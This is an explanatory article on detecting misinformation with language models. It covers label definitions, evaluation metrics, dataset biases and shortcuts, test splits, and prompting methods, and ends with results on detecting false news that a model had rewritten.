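# Detecting misinformation with language models, and why classifier scores do not show how a model will act

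## What a misinformation classifier decides, and how language models came to do it

Automated misinformation detection uses software to sort posts, claims and articles into those that are false or misleading and those that are not. The software is usually a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, most often with a score. Early classifiers for social media, around 2010, used simple measurements such as the length of a post or the age of the account behind it. Since 2019, researchers have increasingly used language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words in very large amounts of text. Researchers either train such a model further on labelled examples or instruct it to do the labelling.

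### False, deceptive, believable

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it the same way. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report instead limits "mis-information" to false information that people share without meaning harm, which makes misinformation and disinformation separate categories.

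*Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (National Academies, 2025) considers including intent in its definition of misinformation but leaves it out. Its reasons are that intent belongs to the person who shares the information, not to the information itself, and that intent becomes very hard to establish once a claim has passed through a network of people. This argument is close to decisive for a classifier that reads only text, because a lie and a sincere repetition of it can have exactly the same wording.

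Researchers do not agree on a definition of misinformation. The National Academies committee cites a review that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research alone, and *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, 2026) notes that as many as 85% of research papers do not report how they define the word. Two classifiers with the same score may therefore have learned different tasks. For example, *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) covers only news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false", which excludes honest mistakes, satire, and conspiracy theories that are hard to check.

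Veracity is whether a claim is true, which people judge against evidence about the world. Credibility is how believable a source or text appears. A post can be high in one and low in the other.

Judging a post by its source can give the wrong answer about whether it is true. *Information Credibility on Twitter* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2011) recounts how, in November 2010, a hacker took over the Twitter account of the Indonesian president's adviser on disaster management and posted a false tsunami warning. Readers had good reason to trust that account about tsunamis. Conversely, an anonymous account with a long record of inventing celebrity deaths might correctly report that a rockfall has closed the coast road, and readers who went by its record would wrongly dismiss the report.

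Presentation alone can change how credible readers find a claim. Castillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers saw the same news headline as it would appear on a traditional news site, a blog or Twitter, and found it significantly less credible on Twitter. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, add that credibility always belongs to either a piece of content or the source spreading it, and that content that lacks credibility may still be true.

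Reliable outlets can also publish false information without being hacked. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer reading list, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than half the books on it did not exist. The writer had used AI for research and had not checked the output. Since he did not intend to deceive anyone, the list was misinformation but not disinformation. An accurate article from a reliable outlet can also be used to support a misleading narrative. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) looks for that pattern, which a check on the outlet's reputation would miss.

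A trust judgement is a language model's stated label or rating of how far to rely on a source or text. It may concern veracity or credibility, depending on what the prompt asks. It consists of a few words the model produces in reply to a question, and is not a measurement of any inner belief.

### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier needs a unit to label, and the choice of unit changes the task. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a study of how well detectors handle unfamiliar data, sorts the field's datasets by whether labels are assigned to single claims, whole articles or publishers. Having experts check single claims produces good labels, but it is expensive and removes each claim from its context. Experts who label whole articles give each one a single verdict, even though an article may contain many true statements and one blatant lie. Experts who label publishers rate each publisher,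 and researchers then give that rating to all its articles. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (2018) also lists work on individual users, such as detecting trolls.

In a thread, a reply such as "sure, and the moon is cheese" means little without the post above it. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, studied Reddit comments on three claims that the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact had rated False, Mostly False and Pants on Fire, its lowest rating. Their classifiers sorted each comment by whether it passed the claim on ("belief"), corrected it ("fact-check") or did neither ("other"). These labels describe what a commenter does with a claim whose veracity has already been settled.

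Publisher ratings are the easiest of these labels to obtain. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of recommendation on X, labels a post low-credibility if all the rated websites it links to are on a list of unreliable ones, and high-credibility if all are on a list of mainstream outlets. This method labelled only about 2.2% of the records, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility. The study uses it because when the platform first recommends a post, nobody has yet ruled on whether its claim is true. That is a reasonable argument for a system that has to act at once. But such labels measure credibility, so a detector trained on them learns to recognise disreputable publishers rather than falsehoods.

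The simplest output is one of two labels. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, ask for "factual" or "nonfactual". PolitiFact's scale has six steps, from True down to Pants on Fire. Other systems return a number, and Srba and colleagues point out that the field has no standard scale for labels or numbers. Language models have also made written explanations common. These help people review the verdict, but Wei and colleagues note that a model may favour coherent reasoning over correct reasoning.

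### Counting the errors

Researchers test a classifier on items whose correct labels they already know and count how often its labels match. Suppose the test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are misinformation. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows invented counts for this example.

| | Labelled "misinformation" | Labelled "acceptable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually misinformation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
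| Actually acceptable | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misinformation, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of misinformation that the classifier flagged, 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of acceptable posts that it did not flag, 860 of 900, or 0.96. One flag in three is wrong despite the high specificity, because acceptable posts outnumber misinformation nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces 40 wrong flags.

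Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a classifier that flags more posts catches more misinformation but also wrongly flags more posts that contain none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.73.

That figure is the F1 for the misinformation class. For the acceptable posts, precision is 860 of 880 and recall is 860 of 900, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the per-class scores, here 0.85, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For example, a classifier that labels every post "acceptable" is right about 900 posts in 1,000, an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 on misinformation is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.47.

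Lee and colleagues report macro-F1 and also balanced their sample, with 100 comments of each class for each of three topics. This keeps any one class from dominating the score, but it makes the test unlike Reddit, where, they note, the real mix of classes is unknown and probably very uneven.

### From hand-picked features to prompts

Castillo and colleagues built one of the early systems, which relied on people for much of the work. They collected tweets from sudden bursts of activity in 2010, used a first classifier to pick out the bursts that concerned news, and paid online workers to judge whether each story was true. For each story, the workers saw ten sample tweets and a one-line description. In a trial round they marked nearly everything "likely to be true", so the researchers removed that option.

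The team then chose dozens of features, the measurable properties that the classifier would use. Some described the message, such as its length, question marks, and positive and negative words. Others described the author, such as the number of followers or days since registration, or the surrounding network, such as the depth of the tree that forms as users retweet one another. The resulting classifier separated credible from non-credible topics with precision and recall of 70% to 80%. However, the labels recorded what workers believed after reading ten tweets, and the team's stated aim was to approximate users' perceptions. The scores therefore measure how well the classifier predicted perceived credibility, and are weak evidence of how well it would have identified which topics were true.

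In 2017, Shu and colleagues defined fake news detection as a function that takes the record of who shared an article, in which post and when, and returns 1 for fake news and 0 otherwise. They used sharing records because they judged hand-crafted text features generally insufficient. People who write fake news intend to mislead and use many styles, sometimes citing true evidence in the wrong context. But sharing records are incomplete and noisy, and a classifier cannot use a retweet tree until people have retweeted the article.

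Language models removed the need to choose text features. In 2019 Jacob Devlin and colleagues published BERT, an encoder, which is a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. According to Lee and colleagues, BERT made a two-step training method standard. The network first trains on a large amount of unlabelled text, in part by filling in hidden words. It is then fine-tuned, which means it trains further on labelled examples of the task and learns which properties of the text go with which label. RoBERTa soon followed, with a better training procedure and more text, as did DistilBERT, which kept about 97% of BERT's performance in a model 40% smaller. Also in 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues applied fine-tuning to fake news with Grover.

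The next change removed the need for most or all of the labelled examples. Tom Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large enough model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Asking for a label this way is called few-shot prompting, or zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples. Chen and Shu tested their detectors zero-shot because they thought it closer to how people would use them. Wei and colleagues describe prompting as needing few resources to start, with results that depend on the wording of the instruction. They describe fine-tuning as more consistent, though the model can learn the quirks of its dataset. They also survey a newer group of systems in which a model splits a claim into parts, searches for evidence on each and then gives a verdict.

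None of these stages has fully replaced the one before. In 2026 Lee and colleagues were still comparing fine-tuned descendants of BERT with commercial models from Anthropic and Google, and website lists are older than any of these models.

### The classifier as a part

A label has no effect until somebody connects it to a consequence, usually through a pipeline, a chain of steps in which the output of one component determines what a later one does. A platform might run each new post through a classifier, send any post that scores above 0.9 to a human moderator, and keep it out of recommendations until the moderator has ruled. The classifier only produces the score. Engineers chose the 0.9 threshold and wrote the rule that holds the post back, and they can change either without changing the model. Srba and colleagues write that the separate signals that feed a credibility score, such as a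 detected persuasion technique, can also go to a search engine, a recommender system, or a display for readers similar to a nutrition label.

In *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of how language models handle sources of differing quality, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) treat this arrangement as typical of the whole tradition. They grant that language models are competent at detecting misinformation when given a few examples or fine-tuned. But they note that researchers usually evaluate the models only as classifiers, meant as components in "larger, hand-engineered pipelines".

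The remark is brief and appears in a review of related work, where it distinguishes the paper's own test from earlier ones, but it describes the studies above well. Castillo and colleagues, Chen and Shu, and Lee and colleagues only compare a classifier's labels with human ones. The remark fits systems that search for their own evidence less well, because a model in such a system takes several actions before it answers. Its final output is still a verdict for somebody else to use, however, and Wei and colleagues list moving beyond "static detection accuracy" as one of the field's open challenges.

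Testing only the labels makes sense when the model is a component in a pipeline, because the engineers' rule determines what happens next. An assistant that browses the web for its user has no such rule unless someone adds one. The same model reads a page, could say how far to trust it if asked, and then writes the answer or carries out the task. If it can correctly label a source as untrustworthy, will it also keep that source from influencing what it writes and does?

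## Choosing labels, examples and test splits

The evidence that language models can recognise untrustworthy material comes from labelled test sets. Before running a model, people chose who would supply the labels, which items to include and which of those to keep back for testing. These choices can greatly affect the scores. In one well-known dataset of tweets, a simple classifier reaches a macro-F1 of 0.96 using only the approximate date of each post.

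### Where the labels come from

Fact-checkers' verdicts are the most careful labels available for single claims. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets and examined 45 of them closely. They credit professional checkers with thorough and consistent reviews. But checkers can review only some claims, and they tend to choose doubtful ones, so dataset builders often get their true examples elsewhere. For example, IFND, an Indian dataset, takes its false items from fact-checking columns and its true ones from mainstream news outlets.

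Taking a claim out of its context can also make its label wrong. Thibault and colleagues describe a statement that PolitiFact rated false because it accompanied a fake video. The dataset entry does not mention the video, and the statement by itself is true. To see how common such problems are, they asked eight experts whether each of 1,230 claims from 29 datasets could be settled from its text. Every expert found that at least half could not be settled without a web search. Some could not be settled even with one, such as a claim, with no place or date, that COVID-19 cases were rising only because testing was. A model can learn from claims like these which topics and wordings fact-checkers tend to rate false, but not how to check the claims.

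Publisher ratings make much larger datasets possible. The dataset in *Yesterday's News* has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. The researchers read 157 of the articles, spread across types of publisher and political leanings, and judged whether each one broke journalistic norms when read alone. They found that 30 probably did, and 26 of those came from publishers rated "unreliable", so the ratings did indicate where the bad articles were. However, the misinformation from conspiracy and pseudoscience sites was almost entirely on the topics for which the rating website had discredited them. An accurate football report on such a site is still labelled "unreliable", so a model trained on these labels can learn to recognise publishers rather than falsehoods.

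The researchers defend publisher labels for the narrower purpose of comparing a model's scores under different conditions. They assume that whatever lowers a score under publisher labels would also lower it under article labels. That seems reasonable for comparisons, but it does not make the labels good enough for judging a single article.

The third option is to have experts read the posts themselves. Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, had four medical professionals label 950 Portuguese messages about vaccines from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. A message counted as misinformation if at least three of the four said so. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts split two against two on 84 messages, and the researchers labelled all of these "non-misinformation".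 This tie-breaking rule decided nearly 9% of the labels, so a model must reproduce its results to match every label.

Agreement also depends on the question. For *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) asked two cancer-care experts to label 400 Reddit posts about cancer, with an oncologist to settle disagreements. The two experts' Cohen's kappa, a version of the measure for two annotators, was 0.85 on whether a post contained misinformation but only 0.30 on how risky the misinformation was. A classifier trained on the risk labels would learn a distinction that the experts could not draw reliably.

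Labels of this kind come closest to what a moderator needs, because specialists judge real posts in their original wording. Their main weakness is scale, since a few hundred posts on one subject cannot cover much of what a general-purpose detector will have to classify.

### The main datasets

The table lists five heavily used datasets and three newer ones. The sizes of the first five come from Thibault and colleagues.

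| Dataset | Contents | Items | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Statements by US politicians, 2007–2016 | 12,836 | PolitiFact's six-step verdicts |
| FakeNewsNet | Articles on politics and celebrities | 23,196 | PolitiFact, and GossipCop, which checked celebrity rumours; publishers for some items |
| Weibo21 | Chinese news posts from the platform Weibo, 2014–2021 | 9,128 | Weibo's own misinformation rulings for fake items; a verification service for real ones |
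| PHEME | Tweets about five breaking news events | 62,445 | Experts and non-experts, who marked rumours and non-rumours |
| ISOT | News articles, 2016–2017 | 44,898 | Publisher: Reuters for true, sites that PolitiFact had identified as unreliable for false |
| WhaVax | WhatsApp messages about vaccines, 2020–2023 | 950 | Four medical professionals (kappa 0.62) |
| Cancer posts of Pessianzadeh and colleagues | Reddit posts from cancer communities | 400 | Two cancer-care experts and an adjudicator (kappa 0.85) |
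| Reddit posts of Ramesh and colleagues | Posts in four categories, 2012–2024 | 2,343 | Themed forums |

A high score means something different on each of these datasets. In PHEME, a rumour is a story that was unconfirmed when it spread and may turn out to be true, so a high score shows that a model can spot unconfirmed stories. FakeNewsNet combines two labelling methods. In the PolitiFact part, according to *Yesterday's News*, the verdict on one claim becomes the label of the whole article that contains it. In the GossipCop part, people verified the articles in one class, and the articles in the other class came from publishers associated with that class's label.

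ISOT has no annotator agreement figure because nobody judged its articles one by one. In *Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit* (2025), Ramesh, Gursale and colleagues sorted posts into true, satirical, misleading and "imposter" content, meaning posts by bots. They took posts from themed forums, relied on the forums' moderators to keep posts on theme, and dropped posts with a score below 1. They don't report an agreement figure either. Their labels seem to depend on the forum, as ISOT's depend on the publisher, so a model could do well by learning how each forum's members write.

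### How a classifier can score well for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label within a dataset but has little to do with what makes an item true or false. For example, all the true articles in ISOT come from Reuters, so a classifier that recognises the Reuters house style can label them correctly without assessing their claims.

Thibault and colleagues tested for shortcuts by giving a simple classifier limited information about each item. In one test, the only input was which of the dataset's 40 most frequent words appeared in the item, excluding function words such as "the". Guessing would score about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.92 on ISOT, 0.82 on IFND and 0.40 on LIAR, which suggests that common words in LIAR do not predict the label.

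In TruthSeeker2023, a dataset of tweets about US politics, all 2,584 tweets containing the word "Harris" are labeled "false", as are all but 44 of the 10,664 containing "Biden". A model trained on these tweets could learn to flag any mention of either politician.

Dates can work the same way when researchers collect true and false items at different times. The first digits of a tweet's ID number show roughly when it was posted. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) proposes training a classifier on those digits alone as a routine check. When Thibault and colleagues did this for Twitter16, a set of 818 tweets, the classifier scored the 0.96 mentioned above. GPT-4, which they had not trained on the dataset, scored 0.56 when it judged the claims without web search. Choosing by score alone would therefore favor the classifier, even though it had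 no access to the text of the tweets.

Style is a harder case because it sometimes carries real information. In WhaVax, misinformation messages have almost three times as many capital letters as other messages and about four times as many emojis, so a classifier that uses these cues will often be right. But dos Santos and colleagues report a furious message, mostly in capitals, that blamed a politician for hundreds of thousands of deaths because he had refused to buy vaccines. The medical experts did not consider it misinformation, but 18 of the 20 models tested did. A detector that treats an angry style as a sign of misinformation would flag angry people more often than calm ones, whatever they were saying.

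Leakage is a related problem, in which information about the test items reaches the model during training. Near-duplicates are a common cause. If one copy of an article is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can classify the test copy by memorizing the label. *Yesterday's News* removed duplicates, which made up about 22% of the articles it gathered. Dos Santos and colleagues removed messages almost identical in meaning, about 5% of their collection, before choosing which to label.

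Large language models introduce a form of leakage that the dataset's builder cannot remove. LIAR ends in 2016 and ISOT in 2017, and today's models have trained on later text that may well include PolitiFact's verdicts. Thibault and colleagues warn that a substantial part of their collection could be in the training data of the models they tested. A model might then answer correctly by reproducing a verdict from its training data, which it could not do for a new claim.

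A model may also have learned about an item's source in training, even if the item itself was not in the training data. *Yesterday's News* tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those steps often referred to what the models had already learned about the reliability of publishers and people. Such information is useful in practice, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar outlet. The most direct remedy is to test on items published after the model's training data ends.

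### Splitting by date, topic and source

Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. The same events, publishers and running stories then appear in both parts, so every shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. To find out how much a score depends on these shortcuts, researchers can instead reserve for testing everything after a certain date, on certain topics or from certain sources.

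*Yesterday's News* compares these splits. The researchers fine-tuned a model related to BERT on articles labelled by publisher and measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The table shows the model's scores on articles like those in training and on the held-back articles.

| Articles held back for testing | Score on familiar articles | Score on held-back articles |
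|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Performance falls most on right-leaning publishers. A model trained on centrist and left-leaning outlets was little better than chance at telling reliable right-leaning outlets from unreliable ones. A platform that used it would misjudge right-leaning outlets much more often than you would expect from its score on the random split.

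The COVID-19 result looks encouraging because the model did no worse on an event that was not in its training data. The researchers attribute this to established publishers writing about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. We would expect the same result if the model were recognising publishers. Its training data could not have shown which claims about a new virus were true.

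The 0.13 drop across years is probably too high as an estimate of how fast a detector goes out of date. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 did about equally well on one another's years, and much of the drop comes from 2017, where models trained on other years scored between 0.26 and 0.34. The mix of publishers in the collection changed over time, and the researchers think this explains much of the difference.

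When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher of each type in the training set, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though the set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. ISOT is close to this worst case because all its true articles come from Reuters.

Scores fall even more steeply on collections of rumours from Twitter. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) compares random splits with splits by date. On the Twitter15 dataset, the best model's accuracy was at least 39.4% lower under the date splits, and some models did worse than random guessing at identifying false rumours. *It's about Time* (2023) gives the likely reason. Most posts about a rumour appear within a very short period, so a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set,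 while a date split keeps them together. Under both kinds of split, BERT was mostly right about posts whose topic appeared in its training data, and its errors were often on new topics.

Random splits can still be useful. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* points out that some real tasks involve a known topic, such as finding more tweets that link 5G to COVID-19. The language models in that study did very well on such tasks but poorly on a version of PHEME that tested them on a different topic from their training data. The split should match the detector's intended use, so a detector for breaking news should be tested on stories that were not in its training data, and a detector for unfamiliar websites should be tested on websites that were not in its training data.

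Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 well-cited papers and found that evaluation was often not independent of training. Even careful recent work often does not establish that independence. For example, Dos Santos and colleagues removed near-duplicates from WhaVax but then split the messages at random, eight times. Repeating the split shows how much the score varies from one random split to another, but not what would happen with a vaccine that nobody had yet discussed.

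### News text and users' posts

Many datasets described as social media contain a lot of writing by journalists, because news organisations post there too. If models classify that writing more accurately, their average score over the whole dataset will overstate how well they classify posts by ordinary users.

*Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (Belanger, 2026) tested this with 1,032 short claims, half written by news organisations and half by users. All but 41 came from collections of Bluesky and Truth Social posts, so even the news organisations' claims were mostly social media posts. Each half had equal numbers of true and false claims about health, politics and war. Six open-weight language models labelled every claim, once with no examples in the prompt and once with four.

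The models were usually better on news text. For health claims with examples in the prompt, the estimated chance of a correct label was 88% for news and 77% for users' posts. Without examples, the gap narrowed to 76% against 70% because accuracy fell further on news. Across all claims, the models wrongly flagged 32% of users' true claims and 27% of those from news organisations. They missed 27% of false claims from users and 24% of those from news organisations.

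Politics was an exception. The models did slightly better on users' political posts than on political news (85% against 82%) when the prompt included examples. Fine-tuned versions of BERT also did better on users' political posts, though they did worse on users' posts about health.

Belanger suggests that the models do better on news because their training data contains so much of it, and because journalists write claims in a clear, standard form. That is plausible, but the two halves contain different claims, so the experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that users' claims are harder to judge. A stronger test would put the same claim in both styles. The largest model Belanger used had 70 billion parameters, so the gap may differ for the strongest current models. The results are still a good reason to report scores for users' posts separately.

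### Why a balanced test set is unlike a real feed

Belanger's test set has equal numbers of true and false claims by design, and many others are close to balanced. Balance gives researchers enough examples of each class to measure both kinds of error. But the share of misinformation varies greatly between real feeds. About 30% of the messages in WhaVax, a random sample of vaccine discussion in large public groups, are misinformation. Misinformation appears to be far rarer in the cancer communities that Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied.

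Their work shows how a test set can end up with a much larger share of misinformation than its source. Experts reading random posts would have spent most of their time on harmless ones, so the team first had several language models screen the posts. It then drew 200 that the models agreed were misinformation and 200 that they agreed were not. After the experts labelled these posts, 40% of the test set was misinformation. When the team ran its two chosen classifiers on the remaining 133,813 posts, one flagged 2.2%, the other flagged 2.8%, and both flagged the same 1.3%. These are counts of flags and not true rates, but they are far below 40%, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags when misinformation is this rare.

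Screening also changed the test set, because the experts never saw the posts on which the models disagreed. Those posts are likely to be the difficult ones, so leaving them out probably raised both the classifiers' scores and the experts' agreement of 0.85. The models also agreed on many wrong labels. The experts found only 161 misinformation posts in the whole set, so at least 39 of the 200 posts that the models had agreed to call misinformation were not.

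The harmless items in a test set can be unrepresentative as well. Belanger used only claims that fact-checking could settle as true or false, and left out "mostly true" and mixed verdicts. People's feeds also contain many opinions, jokes and questions that nobody could fact-check. Subjective material is common even in news. *Yesterday's News* had a language model rate a sample of its articles, and the model placed about 73% at "mixed" or more subjective. A classifier tested only on clear-cut claims may behave unpredictably on the rest.

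A realistic test is difficult mostly because experts must label so many posts. If 2% of posts are misinformation, they must read about 5,000 random posts to find 100 examples. A compromise that requires less labeling is to train and compare models on a set enriched with misinformation, then have experts check a random sample of the posts the chosen model flags in the real feed and another of the posts it passes.

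## Classifying posts by prompting, with and without evidence

Prompting turns a general-purpose language model into a classifier without further training. Someone writes an instruction, a program inserts each post into it, and the model's reply becomes the label. A first version takes minutes to write, and changing the definition of misinformation only requires editing a sentence. But the labels depend heavily on the instruction's wording and on the information the model learned in training.

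### From an instruction to a label

Consider an invented post: "Port Ellery's water plant stopped adding chlorine on Monday and the council is HIDING it. Boil everything!!" A zero-shot prompt for it could read:

> Decide whether the post below contains misinformation.
>
> MISINFORMATION: the post makes at least one factual claim that is false or misleading, whatever the writer intended.
>
> ACCEPTABLE: anything else, including opinions, jokes, questions and complaints.
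>
> Post: [text of the post]
>
> Reply with one label and nothing else.

The first line gives the task, the next two define the labels, and the last restricts the reply so that a program can read it.

Published prompts often don't define their labels. dos Santos and colleagues, who built the WhaVax dataset of WhatsApp messages about vaccines, told models only that 0 meant non-misinformation and 1 meant misinformation. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had models call news outlets "reliable" or "unreliable" and deliberately left both words undefined to find out what the models already associated with them. That suits an experiment, but a moderation tool needs a definition in the prompt because platforms define misinformation differently and the model has no other source for a particular platform's definition.

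Even so, adding a definition to the prompt does not guarantee better labels. In *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with five older models (GPT-3.5 and four open models with six or seven billion parameters) on three datasets. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but macro-F1 rose in only seven and fell in seven. The datasets were unbalanced, so the definition probably pushed some models towards the more common label. The team also reported the best of three wordings for each type of prompt, which inflates all the scores.

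The program must then convert the reply into a label. In *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) let the model answer freely, because earlier work had found that strict format rules can make answers worse. Their program searched the reply for a matching word. If it found none, it sent the reply back with a second prompt asking the model to sort it into "yes", "no" or "abstain". They did this for 18 questions about each article, such as whether it cites an expert or makes sensationalist claims, and combined the answers statistically into one verdict.

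Some replies fit no label. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether paragraphs of financial news were true. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,099 unusable replies and GPT-4.1 gave none. The researchers calculated accuracy over the usable replies only, which is fine for a benchmark if they also report the failures, as they did, but a working system has to do something with every post. Models also sometimes refuse to answer. In *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers*, Tai, Patni and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently refused to rate one report about the "deep state", the kind of content a moderator would most want rated.

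Researchers can also prompt a model for a number. Tai and colleagues requested a credibility rating from 1 to 5 and treated anything below 3 as low credibility. With a numeric rating, the operator can change the threshold later, but a model's stated score or confidence may not match how often it is right.

To make the Port Ellery prompt few-shot, its writer adds posts with their labels above the new one:

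> Post: "Vitamin C cures measles in two days." Label: MISINFORMATION
>
> Post: "THEY CLOSED OUR CLINIC AND NOBODY ASKED US!!!" Label: ACCEPTABLE

The second example is deliberately written in an angry tone because most of the classifiers tested on WhaVax flagged a furious message that the medical experts had accepted. It shows the model that capital letters do not make a post misinformation.

For step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), the last line of the prompt changes to something like "List the factual claims in the post, say how likely each one is to be true and why, then write the label alone on the final line." The program should read only the final line of the model's answer, since the reasoning may mention both labels.

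None of these versions contains information about what happened in Port Ellery on Monday. The model can judge only how plausible such a claim sounds, so the prompt should offer a third label, such as CANNOT TELL, for posts that then go to a search tool or a person.

### What examples and reasoning add

The clearest gain from examples comes from WhaVax. Dos Santos and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B increasing numbers of labelled messages and found that even a few raised its macro-F1 substantially. The gain levelled off at around eight, so they used eight for every other model. They reported results for different numbers of examples only for Llama 3.1 8B, so eight is a sensible starting point but not a known optimum for larger models.

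With eight examples, GPT-5.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.786, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.744 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.734. Qwen 3 30B scored 0.383, which is worse than labelling every message harmless (0.41). GPT-5.1 caught 93.5% of the misinformation, but only 60.7% of its flags were correct. It must therefore have flagged about 46% of all messages, while the experts had labelled 30% as misinformation, so the eight examples evidently did not teach it the experts' standard. Some of its false alarms may be messages on which the experts had split two against two, since the prompt did not include the rule that ties counted as harmless.

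Earlier models responded to examples less predictably. Chen and colleagues tried zero to nine examples and found that most of their models got worse with the first few, then gradually recovered. Models usually did worse with one example than with none. The team's explanation is that so few examples fail to convey the task. Another possibility is that a single example biases the model towards the one label it shows. These results concern GPT-3.5 and small open models, and are a reason to test how the number of examples affects a new model's performance instead of assuming that more examples help.

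Examples help much less when the model lacks a fact. Jiang and colleagues took paragraphs from financial news of April to December 2025 and had GPT-4.1 make a small change to each, such as turning revenue growth of 8% into 28%, making a rising share price fall, exaggerating an analyst's warning or swapping the cause of a loss. After experts reviewed the results, 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs remained. In the main test, a model had to decide whether a single paragraph was true, without the original for comparison or access to search.

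Fourteen models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best, DeepSeek-reasoner, scored 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. With two examples, GPT-4.1 reached 58.4%, the highest score with examples, although the paper's introduction gives the best score as 56.7%. GPT-5 Mini improved the most, from 45.2% to 57.5% with eight examples, while smaller models got worse as the number of examples grew.

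The researchers conclude that models accept plausible text by default and fail to notice distortions that a careful reader could catch. That may be true of the exaggerated warnings, but it is a harsh judgment on the altered numbers. Nothing in a paragraph shows that 28% used to be 8%, and a human analyst without access to the company's accounts would also have to guess. When the models were given the original alongside the altered version and asked to name the type of change, GPT-5 Mini was right 97.7% of the time. That task is easier because the model already knows the text has changed, but the result shows that the models could follow the content.

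The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 65.6% zero-shot to 68.9% with examples and 72.1% with reasoning. Their percentages correspond to a test of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation. The model classified two more posts correctly with examples than zero-shot, and another two with reasoning. A program that always answered "misinformation" would also have scored 72.1%.

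Chen and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the FakeNewsNet dataset from 59% to 74%, but its macro-F1 only from 56% to 58%. On a set of Chinese rumours, reasoning lowered its macro-F1 from 77% to 65%. Current models can reason at length without a special prompt, yet *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, still finds that switching on a reasoning mode can make some models' verdicts worse. Where reasoning did help, the model's existing knowledge limited the gain. We would expect this limit from the Port Ellery case, where reasoning alone cannot reveal whether the plant stopped adding chlorine.

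### Falsehoods that a model has rewritten

If a detector relies on a text's style, changing the style should make a falsehood harder to catch. Chen and Shu tested this in 2023. They had ChatGPT rewrite false news items written by people to be more convincing, in a style that was "serious, calm and informative", while keeping the content the same. They then asked GPT-4 and several weaker models whether each version was factual. The table gives the percentage of false items that GPT-4 caught.

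| Source of the false items | Human-written, direct answer | Rewritten, direct answer | Human-written, with reasoning | Rewritten, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 48.6 | 34.8 | 62.6 | 53.6 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 3.8 | 5.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | 52.7 | 46.5 | 81.0 | 73.3 |

Rewriting made the political and medical items harder to catch. When GPT-4 answered directly, it caught almost no celebrity gossip in either version, so rewriting could hardly lower its detection rate. People also had more trouble with rewritten political items. Ten online workers spotted an average of 40.7% of the human-written ones and 24.2% of the rewritten ones.

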